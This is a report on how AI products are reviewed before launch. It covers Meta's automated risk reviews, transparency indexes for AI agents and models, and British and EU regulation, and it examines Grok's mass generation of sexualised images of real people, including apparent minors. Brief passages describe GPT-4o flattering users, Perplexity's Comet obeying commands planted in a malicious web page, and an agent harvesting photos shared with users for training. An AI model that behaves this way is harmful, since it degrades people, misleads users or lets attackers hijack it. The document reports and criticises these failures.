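*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reports that by March 2026, AI was doing a first pass in most of Meta's reviews and experts were checking its accuracy. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. The new system also scans proposals and code while engineers are still working on them. If this works, it would address one of the main complaints in the interview studies, that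 reviewers get involved too late. Protti says the results are "dramatically better" but gives no figures for missed risks.

The case for automation is stronger than Meta's critics sometimes allow. Suppose a company does 30,000 reviews a year with 60,000 hours of expert time, or two hours per review. If software handles 90% of the reviews, experts can spend 20 hours on each of the remaining 3,000, or ten hours if the company cuts half of its experts. But if the questionnaire misses a serious risk in 1% of the automated reviews, 270 risky products a year are released without expert review. A random audit of 2% of the automated decisions would include only about five of them. The company would need to trace each one it found back to the faulty question and recheck similar products.

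Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its reviews, and both companies argue that routine work shouldn't take up experts' time. A director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed argued for leaving reviews to product teams because a small central group couldn't keep auditing every product. Reviewers who work closely with a product team can raise problems earlier, but they may start to think like its engineers. An interviewee told Ren and colleagues that testers who knew how developers had trained a model tended to choose predictable attacks.

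Having a person approve everything is no guarantee of good judgment, either, as Meta's leaked chatbot rules showed.

### Whose accounts reach the public

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to take part, which would make companies look worse than they are. But people who had seen the most serious problems may have had the most to lose by talking, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

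The questions probably influenced the answers too. The researchers told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, so someone whose advice had been accepted without dispute had less reason to mention it. Outside the academic studies, many speakers have a personal interest in the outcome. A Meta reviewer who might be replaced by software has a reason to distrust it, and Protti has a reason to praise it. Krieger had left Meta about three years before the new process began.

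Testers in China and ethics staff at other technology companies independently complained about late consultation and fixed launch dates, which makes the complaints more credible. However, the studies share a method, interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three reported observing people at work (contextual inquiry). If reviewers generally remember the arguments they lost better than the ones they won, more interviews won't correct that bias.

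Interviewees also see only part of the process. A reviewer whose recommendation a team rejected may never learn that engineers later added a filter for the same problem. Managers can be just as poorly informed. The director who saw no need for a central group told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced because his company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

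## What outside testers and regulators have found

Outsiders can test an AI company's product once it is on sale and count what the company has published about it. Regulators can also demand the company's records, although getting them may take months.

### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what companies disclose about 30 AI agents. To qualify, an agent had to carry out several steps by itself, change things outside the conversation and handle a range of tasks. Either the agent or its maker also had to be prominent. The list includes ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet browser and business tools such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

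The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, on subjects from price to safety testing. They used public documents, demos and comments from the companies, and did not test the agents themselves. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The team found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields across the 30 agents, or 56%. Only about 8% of the other entries in the index were blank. The team found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. It could document outside testing for only three. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores for how well they did their work.

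Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the others, customers could at best read about the underlying model. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that builds on one of them can point to the model maker's tests, but those tests don't cover the tools, memory and permissions the company adds. A fault in one model family could also appear in many companies' products at once, a common-cause failure too widespread for any single launch review to detect.

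HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses assemble agents from templates. HubSpot says a security firm tried to break into the system but doesn't describe the firm's methods or results. Because HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use Breeze, and customers can't inspect the model, each might reasonably expect the other to do the safety testing.

Once a user gives Perplexity's Comet browser a task, they have few ways to intervene until it finishes. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing commissioned by Perplexity, although the company had published research on resisting prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. They didn't need permission to test the browser, and its users were already exposed to the flaw.

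A company with a blank entry may still have tested its product. Microsoft, for example, publishes detailed results for only a handful of the products it reviews, so the index must understate how much testing companies do. Still, Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, so a company with good results could easily have reported them. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments. The index stops at the end of 2025, and some of these companies may have published more since.

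### Falling scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The indicators cover how each company got its training data, how it tested the model and what it knows about the model's use. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected the information with some help from AI agents and checked it by hand.

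The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Large developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and added several companies in 2025. But the added companies can't explain why Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Some companies also stopped publishing certain facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

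Companies published many test results, but outsiders often couldn't tell how the company had run the tests or repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers. Launch reviewers who rely on public benchmarks may have the same problem.

Neither index measures safety, since a company could disclose everything about a dangerous product or very little about one with excellent filters. The scores are more useful for identifying where outsiders have to do their own testing. xAI scored low, and problems with its product later emerged.

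### Faults that outsiders report

Outside researchers also report faults directly to Microsoft, whose Security Response Center processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, according to the company. Microsoft has written response plans for 13 kinds of incident. It also started an alliance of outside red-teamers at 18 universities on six continents.

Several people may report the same flaw, and some reports describe no flaw, so the 11,000 figure doesn't show how many faults Microsoft's reviewers missed. The number can also rise because more people are looking for flaws, which would be good news. A company that pays researchers for reports may well receive more than a company with equally faulty products and no channel for reporting.

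Many companies don't appear to have a channel for reporting flaws. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents they studied had a reward scheme for such reports or a published way to submit them. Someone who found a way to hijack one of the other 12 might have to choose between telling customer service and telling the public.

### Laws that require a check before a change

In Britain and the European Union, some companies have a legal duty to assess risks before they change a product. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes this duty on services where users can encounter what other users post. Each service must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people will see illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, another of the risks to them. It must update these assessments before making any significant change. Ofcom, Britain's communications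 regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In the spring of 2026, Ofcom told large platforms to stop testing products on children. It cited the launch of new AI tools as an example of a change that needs a risk assessment first. By May, five services had agreed to notify Ofcom whenever they update an assessment before a significant change (Ofcom, 2026). The Act doesn't require this notice, so Ofcom may not learn of other services' new features until they are public.

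The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar rule for very large online platforms. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to children and gender-based violence. The platforms must then take measures to reduce these risks.

Both laws require a platform to look for the risk and respond in proportion, but neither sets a pass mark or requires the government to approve a launch. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is significant enough to need an assessment. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was too minor to announce. A company that similarly underestimated a change under these laws could skip the assessment in good faith.

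An Ofcom investigation may clarify how good a risk assessment has to be. In May 2026, Meta launched Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing content that disappears once someone has viewed it. In October, Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the risks first. Ofcom's director of enforcement, George Lusty, compared the duty to testing a new car before selling it. According to LBC's *Ofcom opens investigation into Meta over potential failure to comply*, Meta replied that it had analysed the risks and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch. If so, the dispute is about whether the analysis was good enough. Instants isn't an AI product, but the answer would apply equally to a chatbot that Meta added to Instagram.

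In a preliminary finding, the European Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed could draw people into ever more videos about sadness or body image. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards ineffective. TikTok can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The reasoning should be familiar to makers of companion apps, because the harm builds up over weeks and can't be seen in any single video.

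### What Grok did to people's photographs

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an AI company owned by Elon Musk, who also owns the social network X. People can use it through its app or website, or by mentioning @Grok in a post on X. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that could generate nudity. During the autumn, X users increasingly asked @Grok to undress people in photographs, and the number of requests rose sharply in late December.

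*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) was the first large study, and came from AI Forensics, a European research group. The group collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and 20,000 images that the account generated between December 25 and January 1. It did not select either set by subject. One AI model sorted the posts and another labelled the images, and a person checked the labels on 100 of the images.

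At least a quarter of the messages asked for an image. Of the images, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Most of these were not sexual, but Bouchaud examined them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. The study also found Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda.

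Users made plain requests, such as asking Grok to put a woman in a bikini, and did not need a jailbreak. More than 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, nearly all from someone other than the original poster. In some cases, a teenager had asked for a harmless picture of herself, perhaps as a ballerina, and strangers then replied asking for sexual versions. Grok generated them and posted them where her friends could see them.

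This was a fault of the product as much as of the model. X published the images automatically, often in a conversation that already included the person in the photograph, whereas a user of a separate app would have had to save the image and decide to post it. A test that gave the model written requests and graded the pictures would have missed both facts. The product needed a rule about whose photographs users may alter, and it needed to be tested with other people's photographs.

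The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images. It examined 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and judged 65% of them to be sexualised. According to The Decoder, 101 images in the sample appeared to be sexualised pictures of children, from which the group estimated a total of 23,338. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted only sexualised images of women and reported at least 1.8 million. At the peak, Grok produced nearly 600,000 images of all kinds in a day.

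These estimates agree about the scale, but the figure for children is imprecise. With only 101 cases in the sample, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000, which would still be appalling, to about 28,000. The group also relied partly on AI to judge who looked like a child. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, since 23,000 is the middle of the range and no court has ruled on the images.

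### Whether a check would have caught it

Unlike most faults that slip past a launch review, the one with Grok's images was common and easy to recognise. Even if only one in ten of the images Grok made in late December broke a sensible rule, a tester who tried 30 of the users' requests at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one violation.

xAI didn't have those requests before launch, because large numbers of users only discovered the trick later. But a red-teamer testing an image editor would hardly need them. Microsoft's developers, for example, listed nudity and dangers to children among their main concerns before they trained MAI-Image-1.

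The fix also came quickly. X limited image generation on the @Grok account to paying subscribers around January 9. On its own this was a poor safeguard, because it may have made users easier to trace but did nothing for the people in the photographs. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) criticizes X for charging for the ability instead of removing it. Better filters seem to have followed within days. By January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10%. The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that X then announced it would no longer let anyone ask @Grok for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. If engineers could do most of this in two weeks of January, they could probably have done it before the launch.

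Vergnolle concludes that xAI never built the guardrails, or removed them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some evidence supports this. Internal documents reported by The Washington Post suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while tens of millions of people used the product each month. Spicy Mode shows that xAI wanted the chatbot to produce sexual images of some kind. However, a company can allow nudity and still mean to forbid nude pictures of real people, and some of the other evidence comes from undecided lawsuits. Someone would have to read xAI's records to know what it tested, what it found and who approved the launch.

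Vergnolle read the three annual risk assessments that X had published under the DSA and found that none assessed Grok, although the chatbot was built into the platform. X did treat generative AI in general as a source of risk. In one report, it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Those controls included matching uploads against a list of known abuse images, a method that can't recognise a picture Grok has just made.

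Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X might argue that Grok was a separate product from a separate company, but Vergnolle's reading seems better. If platforms didn't have to assess features supplied by other companies in their group, a platform could avoid assessing almost any feature by moving its development to one of those companies.

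### Eleven months of investigation

Regulators reacted within days, and the main restrictions were in place before the European Commission opened its formal case:

| Date | Regulators and researchers | X |
|---|---|---|
| January 2, 2026 | French authorities open an investigation | |
| January 5 | AI Forensics publishes its study; Ofcom gives X four days to explain itself | |
| January 8 | The Commission orders X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 | |
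| January 9 | | Limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | |
| January 15 | | Announces measures against intimate images of real people |
| January 26 | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| October 14 | Ofcom narrows its investigation | |

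When Ofcom (2026) opened the British case, it said it would examine, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks, and has required a special report on Grok's functions (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Both investigations therefore cover the check before launch as well as the images that followed.

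Neither had reached a decision by early December. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of its case about X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom wanted to finish sooner by concentrating on illegal content. The case still covers the central question, because intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material are both illegal. If Ofcom believes X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year.

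The investigation did find a fault that was not directly linked to the reports about Grok that had prompted it. In some circumstances, users who hadn't proved their age could still see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

It's less clear how well the restrictions on Grok have worked. *The New York Times* found in January that the account on X mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis. But Reuters found that Grok kept generating sexualised images even when users said the person hadn't consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Ofcom neither confirmed nor disputed this in its October update. The results may differ because testers used different versions of Grok, worded their requests differently or accessed it in different places. On January 20, for example, AI Forensics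 could still produce sexualised images of people with the standalone service.

AI-generated content shared on a social network counts as user content under the Online Safety Act. But according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom has said that because of such gaps it could not investigate the creation of illegal images inside standalone Grok.

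Ofcom asked for changes anyway, and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, made some. It restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service. Ofcom reports that the company later also stopped people with British internet addresses from viewing or generating pornography there, and stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. The later restrictions depend on a user's location, so they don't protect people in other countries. Where the law doesn't apply, Ofcom also has few penalties to threaten if the company reverses the changes.

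The same gap would exclude the imaginary companion app if it produced no pornography and didn't search the web. Its makers could release it in Britain without any assessment under the Act, even if it encouraged users to give up their friends. Ofcom's investigation of a real companion service, Joi.com, began three days after the Grok case and concerns age checks for pornography, not emotional dependence.

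### Other rules that apply before release

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make AI systems, whether or not they run a social network. xAI had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice under the Act, which committed it to identifying risks including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. AI Forensics wants the EU's AI Office to investigate whether xAI did so. A promise to identify risks is easier to check than a promise to be safe, because investigators can ask the company for a document from before the launch that identifies them.

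An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in pictures, took effect in the first week of December 2026. The rule is clear enough that testers can check it by uploading a photograph and asking the tool to remove the clothes. Cases near the edge of the rule will be harder. AI Forensics argues that an image of a Muslim woman without her hijab can also be a serious violation, and a rule about nudity or sexual acts wouldn't cover it. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it had yet to enforce the DSA against X. Vergnolle has a point, but the ban also covers tools unconnected to any large platform, and the DSA's rules on systemic risk don't apply to those.

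The amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties include checks before a system goes on sale. Until then, an employer who buys such a system in the EU must rely mostly on other laws and the seller's assurances.

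In the United States, Wan and colleagues point to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so it barely applies to a feature that alters photographs. Federal testing before release is voluntary. Microsoft, for example, has begun research with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on detecting attacks that take over agents. Because companies can decline to take part, a reviewer who wants more time can't cite a federal deadline to the product manager.

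### What a regulator can demand

Staufer and colleagues wrote to the makers of 30 agents and got four substantive answers. A company that receives a formal information request from Ofcom must reply accurately, completely and on time or face a fine. Ofcom can ask for risk assessments, moderation records and figures that the company has never published. It can also request information from former providers and anyone else it believes has it.

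Meta, TikTok and X tried to limit this power in court after Ofcom asked them in February 2026 for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful material. X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. On October 30 the High Court in London ruled for Ofcom.

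Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Ofcom decides what information it needs, and a court will ask only whether that decision was rational. A company can still argue that a request is disproportionate, but it has to prove how much work the request adds to what the law already required. The three companies had made general claims about cost. The court added that a large service can't complain of a burden merely because it is large, since its size creates the risks that Ofcom monitors.

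The ruling should help regulators obtain evidence missing from most accounts of launch reviews, such as the date of an assessment and the names of those who approved it. The public may still not see that evidence. Ofcom has spent most of a year gathering evidence about X and has published very little of it.

This power is also slow to use. The companies received their requests in February, and the court decided in October. AI Forensics, which has no legal powers, collected its sample on January 2 and published three days later. Ofcom has to give X a fair chance to answer, and a rushed decision might be overturned on appeal. But AI companies now replace models every few months. By the time Ofcom decides whether X checked Grok properly in 2025, X's users will have a different image generator, and the finding will mostly help people who review later ones.

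Fines have been modest so far. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Ofcom fined 11 providers a little over £7 million in total, an average of about £640,000 each. A company that expects a fine of that size a year or more after launch could treat it as a cost of releasing early. It would be much harder to do that with a fine near the legal maximum of 10% of revenue.

A regulator can sometimes get results faster by asking a company to change a practice before opening a formal case. In late October 2026, an agent called Grok Bot began collecting material that other people had shared with its users, such as holiday photographs sent to a friend, so that X could train AI on it. The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected and that X agreed within weeks to pause the practice. The commission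 is also talking to a second technology company, which plans to train its models on data from agents but hasn't started yet.
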